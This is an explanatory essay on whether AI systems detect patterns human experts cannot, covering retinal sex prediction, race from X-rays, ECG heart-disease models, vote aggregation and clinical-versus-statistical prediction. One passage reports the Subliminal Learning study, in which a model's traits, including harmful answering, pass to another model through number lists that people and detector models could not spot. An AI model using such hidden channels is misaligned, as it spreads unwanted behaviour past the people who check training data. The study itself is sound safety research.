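# Can AI see patterns that people cannot, and should we defer to its judgement?

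## What does it mean to say that AI sees patterns people cannot?

A computer model can usually identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes one such model and points out that eye specialists cannot readily do the same.

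The model came out of machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Machine learning systems now read medical scans, forecast the weather and predict the shapes of proteins, and they do some of this work better than trained people. Often nobody can say how. Philosophers have long asked when a layperson should take an expert's word, and both laypeople and experts now face the same question about machines.

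People who say that AI sees what we cannot often treat two claims as one. The first is that machines detect patterns that people miss. A pattern here is a statistical relation in data that helps to predict something and also holds in new data. The second claim is that people should therefore defer to machines. To defer is to adopt another's judgement, wholly or largely, because of who or what gives it rather than because you have followed the reasons.

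An AI's ability to detect a pattern that people miss is not enough reason to defer to its judgement. *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on a few thousand photographs to tell male from female retinas. On new photographs, it ranked a male and a female eye correctly in roughly 66% to 73% of pairs. Ophthalmologists given pairs of this kind did no better than guessing, so the network had detected something they had missed. But it was still wrong about three times in ten, and a patient's chart is a better source for their sex. Deference can also be right where there is no hidden pattern, as when people rely on a pocket calculator.

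What would justify deference is that the machine is an epistemic authority, meaning a source substantially better placed than you to reach the truth in some domain. The notion is relative. A second-year medical student is an authority for most patients and not for the consultant. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, counts the ability to detect correlations that no human could discern among the reasons for treating some AI systems as authorities. But Lange would still have you withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

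- the question falls outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- evidence points to bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees;
- you hold evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

A successful detection experiment settles none of these. Under the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, we should defer to a superintelligence because its beliefs are more likely than ours to be true. This reasoning is likewise based on the superintelligence's overall accuracy rather than on its detection of any particular pattern.

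### How to tell whether a model has learned a pattern

*Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) describes a small experiment that illustrates most of the basic vocabulary. Pizzochero and Ratti took thousands of small image patches of lymph-node tissue from two Dutch hospitals, where pathologists had already marked metastases (cancer that had spread). They trained a neural network on patches from one hospital. Training means repeatedly adjusting the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers on the examples are close to the known answers.

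Good answers on the training examples prove little, because a large network can simply memorise them. So Pizzochero and Ratti kept two of the hospital's ten slides out of training and tested the network on those, which is called a held-out test. The network's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.98, meaning it would score a random cancerous patch higher than a random healthy one about 98 times in 100. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1.

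They then ran the same network on all 34,904 patches from the other hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently, and the AUC fell to 0.94. This harder kind of test, on data from a different place, device or population, is called external validation.

To interpret the drop, Pizzochero and Ratti borrow a criterion from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than listing it dot by dot. Listing a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, but if the dots form five evenly spaced bars, a few numbers can describe it. The first hospital's staining habits are also a real pattern by this standard, and Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the network had probably learned some of them along with the look of cancer. Only the look of cancer carried over to the second hospital. A pattern can therefore be compressible and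 still be useless to a doctor elsewhere, which is why the definition above requires it to hold in new data, and it matters a great deal how new those data are.

AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks cases, so it doesn't measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If you halve every probability from a perfectly calibrated model, the order and the AUC stay the same, but events now rated at 40% happen 80% of the time.

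The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2 squared) and 0.64 if it does not (0.8 squared). If half of a set of events happen, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 0.8 for half the events and 0.2 for the rest is also perfectly calibrated if those groups happen 80% and 20% of the time, but scores 0.16 and gives much more information about which events will happen. AUC is usually enough to judge whether a pattern exists. Someone who has to act on the machine's answer also needs to know its calibration, to judge how far to trust a stated 80%.

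### Three ways for a pattern to lie beyond people

"People cannot see it" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The mildest meaning is that the pattern is *unnoticed*. People given the data in its usual form miss the pattern, though they might notice it if someone pointed it out, raised the contrast or gave them a ruler. An ordinary perceptual experiment can establish this.

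A pattern may instead be *unsurveyable*, meaning that people could check it piece by piece but cannot hold it all in mind. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) draws here on Zerilli's distinction between intelligible and fathomable models. A random forest, a program that pools the votes of many decision trees, is intelligible, since a patient reader could work out what every branch does, but it is not fathomable, because nobody can take in the logic of the whole. Showing that a pattern is unsurveyable would require people to verify the parts and agree about them, but then fail to predict what the whole will do in a new case without working through it mechanically. Even then, someone might later find a short summary, which would show that the pattern had only been badly described.

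A system is opaque when people cannot follow how it reached its output, which is a separate matter from whether they can see the pattern it uses. A three-line formula could use a difference in angle too small for the eye to see, and an opaque network can recognise something anyone can see, such as a cat. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) observes that the training of deep networks is well understood, and students in a first course often write the procedure themselves, but the trained network is "fundamentally unsurveyable". Duede thinks the difficulty goes beyond size, because even if you inspect every weight and redo every multiplication, the weights do not stand for anything recognisable in the tissue or weather being modelled, so the parts are no more intelligible than the whole. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*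 (2026) makes a related distinction between systems that people cannot understand in practice because they have so many connections, and systems that no one, including their developers, is in a position to understand.

That last possibility leads to the strongest reading, on which a pattern is *ungraspable*, meaning that people could not understand it even if somebody explained it. The philosopher Paul Humphreys supplied the usual term for the corresponding property of a system, "essential opacity". According to *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), he calls a system essentially opaque to an agent when that agent cannot possibly know the relevant facts about it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) repeats the suggestion that networks may represent aspects of reality that humans are "perhaps not even able to interpret", but it raises this only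 as a possibility.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) makes a serious attempt to say what evidence could show that a language model uses ideas people cannot understand. It first sets aside ideas that people were unlikely to think of but can follow once told. Among the rest, it proposes looking for an internal structure with three properties: researchers can find it reliably across contexts, interfering with it changes what the model does, and attempts to say what it means stay weak or keep shifting while the structure remains stable.

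Pierucci and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. If a network's internal state can take infinitely many values, there are more ways to divide up those states than there are finite descriptions, so some divisions have no description. The argument is sound, but most of these divisions are arbitrary cuts that no model uses, as they say themselves. Real networks also store numbers to finite precision. N possible states can be divided in 2<sup>N</sup> ways, which is an enormous number, but a long enough list could spell out any one of them. For actual machines, the argument therefore gives reason to expect unsurveyable distinctions but no added reason to expect ungraspable ones. Pierucci and colleagues treat the existence of ungraspable distinctions in trained models as an open empirical question.

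The opposite view, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls "explanatory optimism", is no better supported. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important about the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligences, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. The paper offers this as a conjecture and does not argue that it is true. It does usefully distinguish limits of memory and speed, which tools can ease, from concepts that no translation would make understandable to humans.

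The nearest thing to a direct test comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game. They picked concepts carrying information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and turned them into puzzles. Four grandmasters solved more of these puzzles after studying the program's moves. Schut and colleagues conclude that such knowledge is "not beyond human grasp", which is fair for the concepts they tested. But they searched only for concepts that the network encodes in a simple linear form, and they discarded any that they could not teach to another program. The concepts that were hardest to explain may have been filtered out. The experiment therefore shows that people can grasp some of the knowledge peculiar to machines, but not that they can grasp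 all of it.

### Testing whether people can see it

Most claims that AI sees hidden patterns concern patterns people have not noticed, and a model outscoring people is not enough to establish such a claim. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that the best models now detect such portraits better than any human age group measured. Yet 15 of the 19 models were also worse at detecting one image generator's portraits than another's, just as people were. This looks more like better use of the clues people use than access to different ones.

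A stricter test has four conditions. The first is that people and the model must work from the same inputs. If the model reads the full image file while people look at a shrunken copy on a screen, any gap in their results may come from the detail missing from the copy rather than from a difference in ability to see patterns.

To count as unable to see a pattern, people must score at chance. A convenient test is to show them one positive and one negative case side by side and ask which is which. Guessing gives 50%, and the share of pairs a person gets right is on the same scale as a model's AUC. "At chance" means only that the experimenters could not distinguish the score from guessing. The 26 ophthalmologists whom Delavari and colleagues tested averaged 51.6%, but given the spread in their scores, the true average could be as high as about 54%.

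The model must beat chance on data it was not trained on. For medical images, each patient's images must all go in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise the model may score well by recognising the patient.

Finally, people must still do no better than chance after practice with feedback. Without this condition, the experiment may show only that nobody had ever tried to learn the pattern. Ophthalmologists, for example, do not train to tell a patient's sex from the retina, because they already know it.

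Practice can change whether a pattern counts as beyond human perception. Delavari and colleagues found that about fifteen minutes of instruction brought their doctors to 65.9%, roughly level with the network, which suggests that the doctors had merely not noticed the pattern before. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) gave people a tutorial and 50 practice photographs for the same task. They then averaged 54%, slightly better than chance, against 82.9% for a stronger network, so most of the pattern stayed out of their reach. A workable definition of a *pattern beyond human perception* therefore has to allow for degrees: a machine uses the pattern reliably, while people given the same data do no better than chance, or much worse than the machine.

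There is no principled way to decide how much practice is enough. Networks train on thousands of labelled examples, and fifty is not many for a person either, so a finding that people cannot see something always depends on how well they have been taught. A poor score after a short tutorial is evidence that people have not noticed a pattern, but hardly evidence that they could not understand it. Dieck and colleagues therefore go further than their quiz allows when they suggest that some of the remaining cues may be "unconceivable to us".

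### Whether "perceive" has to mean more than "respond to"

A network can detect a pattern in an image of an eye without experiencing the image or knowing what an eye is. Pierucci and colleagues use a functional standard, by which a structure inside a model represents a distinction when it reliably tracks some regularity across a range of contexts and plays a reproducible part in what the model computes. This standard does not require experience. The side-by-side test holds people to a similar standard, since a doctor who feels sure she is guessing but gets 70% of the pairs right has picked up something. If the machine's output carries information that people's answers lack, then the machine has detected something they have not.

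A network can respond reliably to something in an image without anyone knowing what that something is. When the first retinal results appeared, Dieck and colleagues recall, people wondered whether the network had found a difference in the blood vessels or the optic nerve, or was just picking up traces of mascara. A network that detected mascara would pass a test on held-out photographs from the same clinics without having learned anything about retinas. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features behind the prediction as elusive, despite researchers' attempts to identify them with heat maps and measurements.

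## Have machines found patterns that human experts could not see?

Machines have found such a pattern in at least one case. Neural networks tell male retinas from female ones far better than the eye specialists who have tried the same task. In most of the other famous cases, researchers tested the machine on thousands of patients but assumed, without testing, that experts could not do the task. The main exception is a study of heart traces, in which cardiologists attempted the same task and scored thirteen percentage points lower than the machine.

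### Sex from a photograph of the retina

The retinal result was a by-product of research on heart disease risk. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) tested whether a quick photograph of the eye could supply some of the facts doctors use to estimate that risk. They trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients, some from UK Biobank, a health study of British volunteers, and the rest from EyePACS, an American service that screens for diabetic eye disease. Sex was one of the facts the networks learned to predict, with an AUC of 0.97 on patients kept out of training in both collections (12,026 from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS).

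The networks' other predictions varied widely in accuracy. Their age estimates were off by 3.3 years on average, compared with 7.1 for guessing the average age for everybody. They were weaker on smoking, with an AUC of 0.71, and for long-term blood sugar they barely improved on guessing the average. For heart attacks and similar events in the next five years, the AUC was 0.70, against 0.72 for a standard European risk calculator, and only 150 such events occurred among the test patients. So the photographs contained information about future heart disease that nobody had known how to extract, but no more than doctors could already get from the calculator.

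Poplin and colleagues did not test doctors on the same task. They explain that no established baseline existed for making these predictions from a retina, so they compared the networks with guessing. Both test sets came from the organisations that had supplied the training photographs, so the networks were tested on held-out data but not externally validated.

Korot and colleagues, clinicians using a commercial tool that requires no programming, trained a model on 173,819 photographs of 84,743 UK Biobank participants. On later UK Biobank photographs, it reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a specialist eye hospital in London.

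Most of that drop came from diseased eyes. The model was right for 85.4% of the Moorfields patients whose fovea (the pit at the centre of the retina, used for sharp vision) was healthy, but for only 69.4% of those with disease there. That is some evidence that the model uses the tissue rather than a cue like mascara, which disease in the fovea should not affect. Korot and colleagues also ran the model on 714 photographs that retina specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, and it still got 77.0% right.

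*Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) trained a new network on retinal photographs of Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore. Its AUC was 0.94 using all of a person's photographs and 0.87 using a single one. It dropped to 0.69 on 649 photographs that happened to miss the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. The study confirms that the pattern exists in other populations, but because it used a new network, it doesn't show that a network trained in Britain would find the pattern there.

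None of these three studies tested people. The human baseline comes from the two smaller experiments described earlier, and both suggest that expertise doesn't help. In the 2023 experiment by Delavari and colleagues, ophthalmologists did no better before instruction than 31 people with no training in eyes. Dieck and colleagues ran an online quiz with 210 people, and the 30 ophthalmologists among them again did no better than the rest. The best scorers reached about 70%, and pooling everybody's answers gave 58%, against 82.9% for the network. Since all the quiz participants had practised first, this is a measured case of a pattern beyond human perception.

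### Whether ordinary measurements already carry the signal

Some of the pattern turns out to be simple. Dieck and colleagues were replying to a paper by Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), who photographed the right eyes of 112 healthy young volunteers. Instead of training a neural network, Yamashita's team measured features that ophthalmologists already had names for, such as the angles of the main blood vessels, the shape of the optic disc and the colour of the retina around it. They then fitted a formula that adds up seven of these measurements, each with its own weight.

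The formula had an AUC of 0.78. The women's retinas were greener and bluer and the men's redder, perhaps because the tissue behind the retina is thinner in men and its large blood vessels show through. In women, one of the main arteries also ran closer to the centre of the retina. To the extent that the networks rely on these differences, people could have found the pattern with a ruler and image software, but apparently nobody had looked. The sample was small, though, and Yamashita and colleagues tested the formula only on volunteers from the same group, leaving out one at a time.

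Dieck and colleagues arrived at the vessel angles from the other direction. They covered parts of a photograph with a grey square, moved the square around and recorded where it changed their network's answer. In about 80% of 120 photographs the area around the optic disc mattered strongly, and in about half the centre of the retina did too. They then tried out explanations:

- They marked the disc and the fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions overlapped too much between the sexes to separate them.
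- Women's retinas might have a distinctive mosaic, because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. But the network also classified as female 33 of 36 photographs from people with Turner syndrome, who have only one X chromosome, so the mosaic could not be the cue.
- The angles between certain vessels did differ between the sexes.

The cue taught in the quiz was the vessel angle, and the low scores suggest that the network also uses other features.

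The gap has narrowed only slightly since. Yamashita's group now takes 42 measurements per eye, which gave an AUC of about 0.80 in 1,653 adults on the Japanese island of Kumejima. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, the group accepts that its measurements may not capture the whole difference between the sexes, given that a network can reach 0.97.

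However, comparing 0.80 with 0.97 mixes up the kind of method with the amount of data. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier networks by the size of their training sets. The following comparison adds the measurement studies to that list.

| Study | Method | Training photographs | AUC | Human baseline |
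|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | Network | 1,779,020 | 0.97 | Assumed |
| Korot and colleagues | Network | 173,819 | 0.93 | Assumed |
| Betzler and colleagues | Network | 137,511 | 0.87 per photograph, 0.94 per person | Assumed |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2023 | Network | 3,306 | 0.73 | Measured: chance before instruction |
| Delavari and colleagues, 2025 | Network | 2,071 | 0.75 | Taken from the 2023 experiment |
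| Yamashita and colleagues, 2020 | Seven measurements | 112 | 0.78 | None |

The networks trained on only a few thousand photographs did no better than the ruler. The large advantage appears only with more than a hundred thousand. These studies used different patients and cameras, so the trend is only suggestive, but we would expect it if a few strong cues are easy to measure and the rest of the signal is spread across many weak ones. A person could then check each weak cue but could not add them all up by eye. Nobody has yet listed the cues, so this explanation remains a guess. Nothing in the retinal work suggests a pattern that people could not understand if someone explained it.

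The 2025 study used 2,967 photographs from people with diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Delavari and colleagues closely matched the men and women for age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease, so that the network could not use those differences to guess sex. A network that had first learned the task on healthy eyes got 69% of the test photographs right. Heat maps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the centre of the retina in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men, so the team suggested that the disease may develop differently in men and women.

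They also suggest that diabetic eyes may contain extra signs of a person's sex, because their network matched or beat earlier ones that had more training data. The evidence for this is thin, since the network scored 0.75 against 0.73 for their own 2023 network, and each figure is uncertain by about 0.05 either way. The study also did not test doctors on diabetic eyes.

### Race from X-rays and scans

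Radiologists know of no reliable sign of a patient's race in an X-ray. But in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained ordinary neural networks to predict it with great accuracy. They used patients' self-reported race as the labels, and they treat race as a social category, not a biological one.

The study mainly used three American collections of chest X-rays, covering about 209,000 patients. Networks trained on one collection and tested on the other two had AUCs between 0.91 and 0.98, depending on the collection and the racial group. This is proper external validation, on a larger scale than in the retinal studies. Networks for chest CT scans had AUCs of 0.87 and 0.90 at new hospitals. For mammograms, the AUC was 0.81, with no external test.

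Gichoya and colleagues then checked whether the networks could be relying on something obvious. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with 0.54, and the diseases recorded for each patient with 0.61 at most. A model given age, sex, disease and build together reached only 0.65. Darkening the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density had almost no effect. However, the AUC was only 0.75 after training on a set of X-rays in which diseases were equally distributed, which suggests that disease plays some part.

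Adding random noise to the test images lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them lowered it to between 0.64 and 0.72. Part of the loss may have occurred because the network had not been trained on noisy or blurred images. When the researchers shrank the training images as well as the test images, the AUC stayed above 0.95 down to 160 by 160 pixels. It was still better than chance at 4 by 4 pixels, when each image was only sixteen grey squares.

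They also trained networks on images filtered to remove the broad shapes and shading, leaving only fine texture. The networks still did well when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) cut each chest X-ray into a three-by-three grid and trained a network on one square at a time to distinguish White patients from everyone else. Squares from the top row gave AUCs of 0.87 or 0.88, the middle row 0.81 or 0.82, and the bottom row between 0.60 and 0.75. Blanking out any single square and using the other eight gave about 0.91, so a hospital's marker in the corner of the film cannot explain the result.

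In the same paper, Banerjee and colleagues report that a network can learn this information without being trained to. They took a network trained only to detect disease, froze it, and trained a new final layer to predict race from its internal state. The new layer did so with AUCs between 0.80 and 0.86. This shows that the network's internal state contained information about race, but not that the network used it in its diagnoses. If it did, a radiologist looking at the same X-ray could not tell.

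The team tested the machines carefully but did not test radiologists. For the human baseline, Gichoya and colleagues relied on what they call a "widely held, but tacit, belief" that the task is almost impossible. They wrote in the 2021 version that human experts cannot do it, and more cautiously in the published version that the task is "generally not understood to be possible". The belief may well be right, and it is hard to doubt for the filtered images. But radiologists have had no reason to practise the task, and the ophthalmologists' scores rose considerably after they were trained on their own task.

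The race studies therefore support the claim that radiologists have not noticed the pattern. The pattern may also be unsurveyable, because the signal is spread over most of the image and appears in both coarse shapes and fine texture. It is less clear whether this is a single pattern. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race less well from ultrasound videos of the heart and did not generalize well to another hospital. It attributes their limited success to other patient characteristics that differ between groups. *Bias in vital signs* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone, without an image.

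### Heart disease in ordinary electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap, routine test that records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Doctors normally need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, to diagnose structural heart disease, which includes faulty valves and weakened or thickened heart muscle. Many patients with treatable disease don't get an echocardiogram until they have symptoms. If a neural network could detect structural disease from an ECG, doctors could use it to decide whom to scan.

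EchoNext, a network that Poterucha, Jing and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2025, is the best-known attempt. Its developers had more than a million ECGs paired with echocardiograms, from over 230,000 patients at eight New York hospitals, so they could use each echocardiogram to label the matching ECG correctly. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* (Otabor and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85 for EchoNext on patients from those hospitals.

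Cardiologists who read ECG traces for hidden heart disease were right 64% of the time, and the neural network EchoNext was right 77% of the time, according to The Loh Down on Science's *AI’s on Pulse Patrol*. When the cardiologists could also see the network's risk score, their accuracy rose to 69%, Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports. They would have been more accurate if they had copied the network's answer. The medical news site AJMC (2025) quotes the developers as saying that this "warrants further exploration".

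The comparison is a fair test of reading ECGs but not of cardiology. ICNS, a Spanish site that summarised the study, points out that the cardiologists did not have the patient's history or a physical examination, as they would in a clinic. Accuracy also depends on what share of the traces came from sick patients, so the 64% alone does not show how far the cardiologists were from guessing.

*Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* lists several marks that valve disease can leave on an ECG, including signs of an enlarged chamber and delays in conduction. Doctors have long read these by eye, with limited success. The same review calls the patterns that networks use "imperceptible to human readers", but a gap of thirteen points is weak support for that phrase. The network may be detecting signs no cardiologist could see, or it may be weighing the familiar ones more consistently. In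 *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*, Shaulian, Zeltser and Makaryus (2026) write more cautiously that conventional reading "may not capture subtle signals".

A machine can outscore experts without finding a pattern they cannot see. Cardiologists can recognize abnormal heart rhythms, for example, but *Revolutionizing electrocardiography* describes a test on twelve kinds of rhythm in which internists scored 55%, emergency physicians 73%, cardiologists 83% and a network 90%. The machine's lead also depends on which doctors take the test. If the researchers had recruited only internists, it would have been 35 points instead of 7.

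Better evidence that EchoNext finds disease ordinary care misses comes from patients with no earlier heart imaging. In 2023 its developers ran it on the ECGs of more than 84,000 such patients, without acting on its scores. Medical Dialogues reports that it could have flagged nearly 2,000 cases of structural heart disease that would otherwise have gone undetected. In a small prospective pilot, 73% of the patients it rated high-risk had previously unrecognised disease. A careful cardiologist might have questioned some of these patients' ECGs, so the figures measure what the health system overlooks, not just what experts cannot see.

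Outside tests have begun, but so far they address a narrower question. Otabor and colleagues tested a smaller version, EchoNext-Mini, on 45,878 patients from another hospital database. All of them later had an echocardiogram, which a doctor usually had some reason to order. Isleyen and Bulut (2026) point out in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation* that the scan could take place up to a year after the ECG. The typical gap was two days, but in the slower cases the disease may have developed in between, in which case the model would have predicted it rather than detected it.

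An older model, rECHOmmend, used more than two million ECGs to predict which patients would be found to have structural heart disease within a year, with an AUC of 0.91. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* reports that when the model was set to catch 90% of cases, 42% of the patients it flagged had the disease. More than half the alarms were therefore false, but the model is still useful for deciding whom to scan.

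Atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often comes and goes, is the clearest example of a condition hidden in an ECG that a cardiologist would read as normal. Doctors diagnose it from the irregular rhythm. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* lists it among the hidden conditions that networks can infer from an ECG, even when the heart is beating normally during the recording. The usual sign is then absent, so it is reasonable to assume that cardiologists would miss it. But that assumption is about their current methods, and it doesn't show whether they could learn to see a subtler sign.

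As tests of human perception, the ECG studies support only the weakest version of the claim, which is that experts miss information when they read ECGs in the usual way.

### Authors' traits and hidden signals in text

Written text poses a different problem, because people can read all of it. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gave language models comments by Reddit users and asked for facts such as the writer's age, home town and occupation. The best model's first answer was right about 85% of the time. But the correct answers came from human annotators who had read the comments and inferred the traits themselves, so the test cannot reveal a pattern that people miss. It does show that a machine can do the work much faster and more cheaply, which matters for privacy.

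In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed one language model to love owls and had it produce long lists of numbers. They removed everything but the numbers and trained a second model on the lists. When they asked the second model for its favourite animal, the answer was owls more than half the time, up from about one time in eight before the training. Other traits transferred in the same way, including a tendency to give harmful answers.

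Cloud and colleagues looked through the data themselves and found no sign of the trait, and language models that they asked to detect it also failed. They did not run a controlled test with human readers, but a person seems very unlikely to succeed, because the effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were built from different base models. The numbers seem to transmit the trait only to a network whose initial weights were nearly the same as the teacher's.

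This is the best candidate for a pattern that people cannot see for reasons other than inattention, though they can still grasp it. Cloud and colleagues proved that when a teacher and a student network share a starting point, a small enough step of training the student on the teacher's outputs cannot move it away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. People can follow that proof, but the pattern is unsurveyable because they cannot look at a list of numbers and work out that training on it will produce a preference for owls in the student.

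## How can a model pick up what people miss?

A model can outscore people by adding up many weak cues, by applying the same rule every time, or by learning from more cases, more facts about each case, or signals that nobody examines. Consistency raises accuracy without revealing any new pattern. Most comparisons of models with experts report a single score that combines all three advantages.

### Adding up many weak cues

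Suppose a photograph contains 1,001 cues to a patient's sex, and each cue alone points to the right answer 52% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. Suppose too that the cues are independent, so one being wrong doesn't make the others any more or less likely to be wrong. A program that takes a majority vote is right whenever at least 501 cues are right. On average 520.5 of them are, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 15.8. That average is about 1.27 standard deviations above the halfway point of 500.5, so on a bell curve the vote is right for about 90% of photographs.

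The mathematics comes from the French philosopher Condorcet, who applied it to juries in 1785. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) states that if jurors vote independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority of any odd-sized jury is more likely to be right than a single juror. As the jury grows, its accuracy approaches certainty.

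A person who examined these cues one by one would probably dismiss them all. Showing that a single cue beats a coin takes about 4,900 photographs, if you accept a 5% risk of being fooled by a useless cue and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The calculation is

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.4996) / 0.02)² ≈ 4,900

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for those two risks, 0.5 and 0.4996 are the standard deviations of one right-or-wrong answer at 50% and 52%, and 0.02 is the gap between them. A doctor who saw twenty patients a day and kept a perfect tally would need about a year of working days to settle the question for one cue.

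A model only has to guess which way each cue points, and some of the guesses can be wrong. With 1,000 labelled photographs, simple counting would get the direction right for about 90% of the cues, and a vote among the cues would then be right on about 84% of new photographs. With 100 labelled photographs, the vote would be right only about 64% of the time. This may partly explain why the retinal networks with the largest training sets did so much better than the rest. The vote is also far easier to check than the cues, since a dozen new photographs are usually enough to show that a vote that is right 90% of the time does better than chance.

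Real cues overlap, however. Two measurements of the same blood vessel tend to be wrong on the same photographs, so their errors don't cancel. If every pair of cues has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of correct cues (the square of its standard deviation) grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of cues. For 1,001 cues and a correlation of just 0.01, the factor is 11. The standard deviation rises from 15.8 to 52.4, and the vote is right only about 65% of the time, the same as a vote of 91 independent cues. Adding more cues of the same kind would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be only as accurate as 100 independent ones, which is not much above 65%.

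*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives the general result that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. How much smaller depends on more than the correlation between pairs. The 65% figure assumes a bell curve, and Kaniovski proves that for some other distributions correlation does not change the majority's accuracy. Still, we shouldn't expect near-certainty from adding more cues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls the idea that huge groups are infallible "untenable".

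### Weighing the same facts the same way

Psychologists compared experts with formulas long before machine learning. In 1954 Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, about whether experts who combine facts in their heads predict better than a fixed rule. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reports that Meehl reviewed 20 studies and concluded that the rules led to better decisions.

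The result has held up well. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, covering 136 studies mostly about medical and psychological predictions, found that rules typically did as well as people or better. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a later preface in which Meehl wrote that no more than 5% of studies favoured the clinician.

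Many of these rules were weighted sums of a few scores, which leaves little room for a hidden pattern. *Man versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) showed how such a simple rule can still outperform people. Goldberg used data from 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum that predicted that person's ratings as closely as possible. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses in the fitting, so each model could learn only how its psychologist rated patients.

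Still, 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologists they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, it was more accurate than its psychologist in 72% of comparisons. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Who or what made the prediction | Correlation with diagnosis |
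|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Simple formula using five of the scores | 0.44 |
| Best possible weights for all 11 scores | 0.46 |

Goldberg's explanation is that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they give different answers to the same case on different days. A formula fitted to their answers keeps their usual weighting of the facts and drops the fluctuations. The reasoning fits in one equation:

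r = G × R<sub>e</sub> × R<sub>s</sub> + C × √(1 − R<sub>e</sub>²) × √(1 − R<sub>s</sub>²)

Here r is the psychologist's accuracy. R<sub>e</sub> is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis (0.46), and R<sub>s</sub> is how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings (0.77 on average). G is the agreement between those two weighted sums (0.68). C measures anything the psychologist gets right that no weighted sum of the scores would (0.08).

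The model's accuracy is G × R<sub>e</sub>, or 0.31. The psychologists lost about 0.072 in accuracy by departing from their own usual weights, but regained about 0.046 because some of the departures were sensible. The model was more accurate because it avoided the random departures, although it also lost the sensible ones. Averaging the 29 psychologists removed much of the noise while keeping more of the good judgement, and modelling that average did not make it more accurate.

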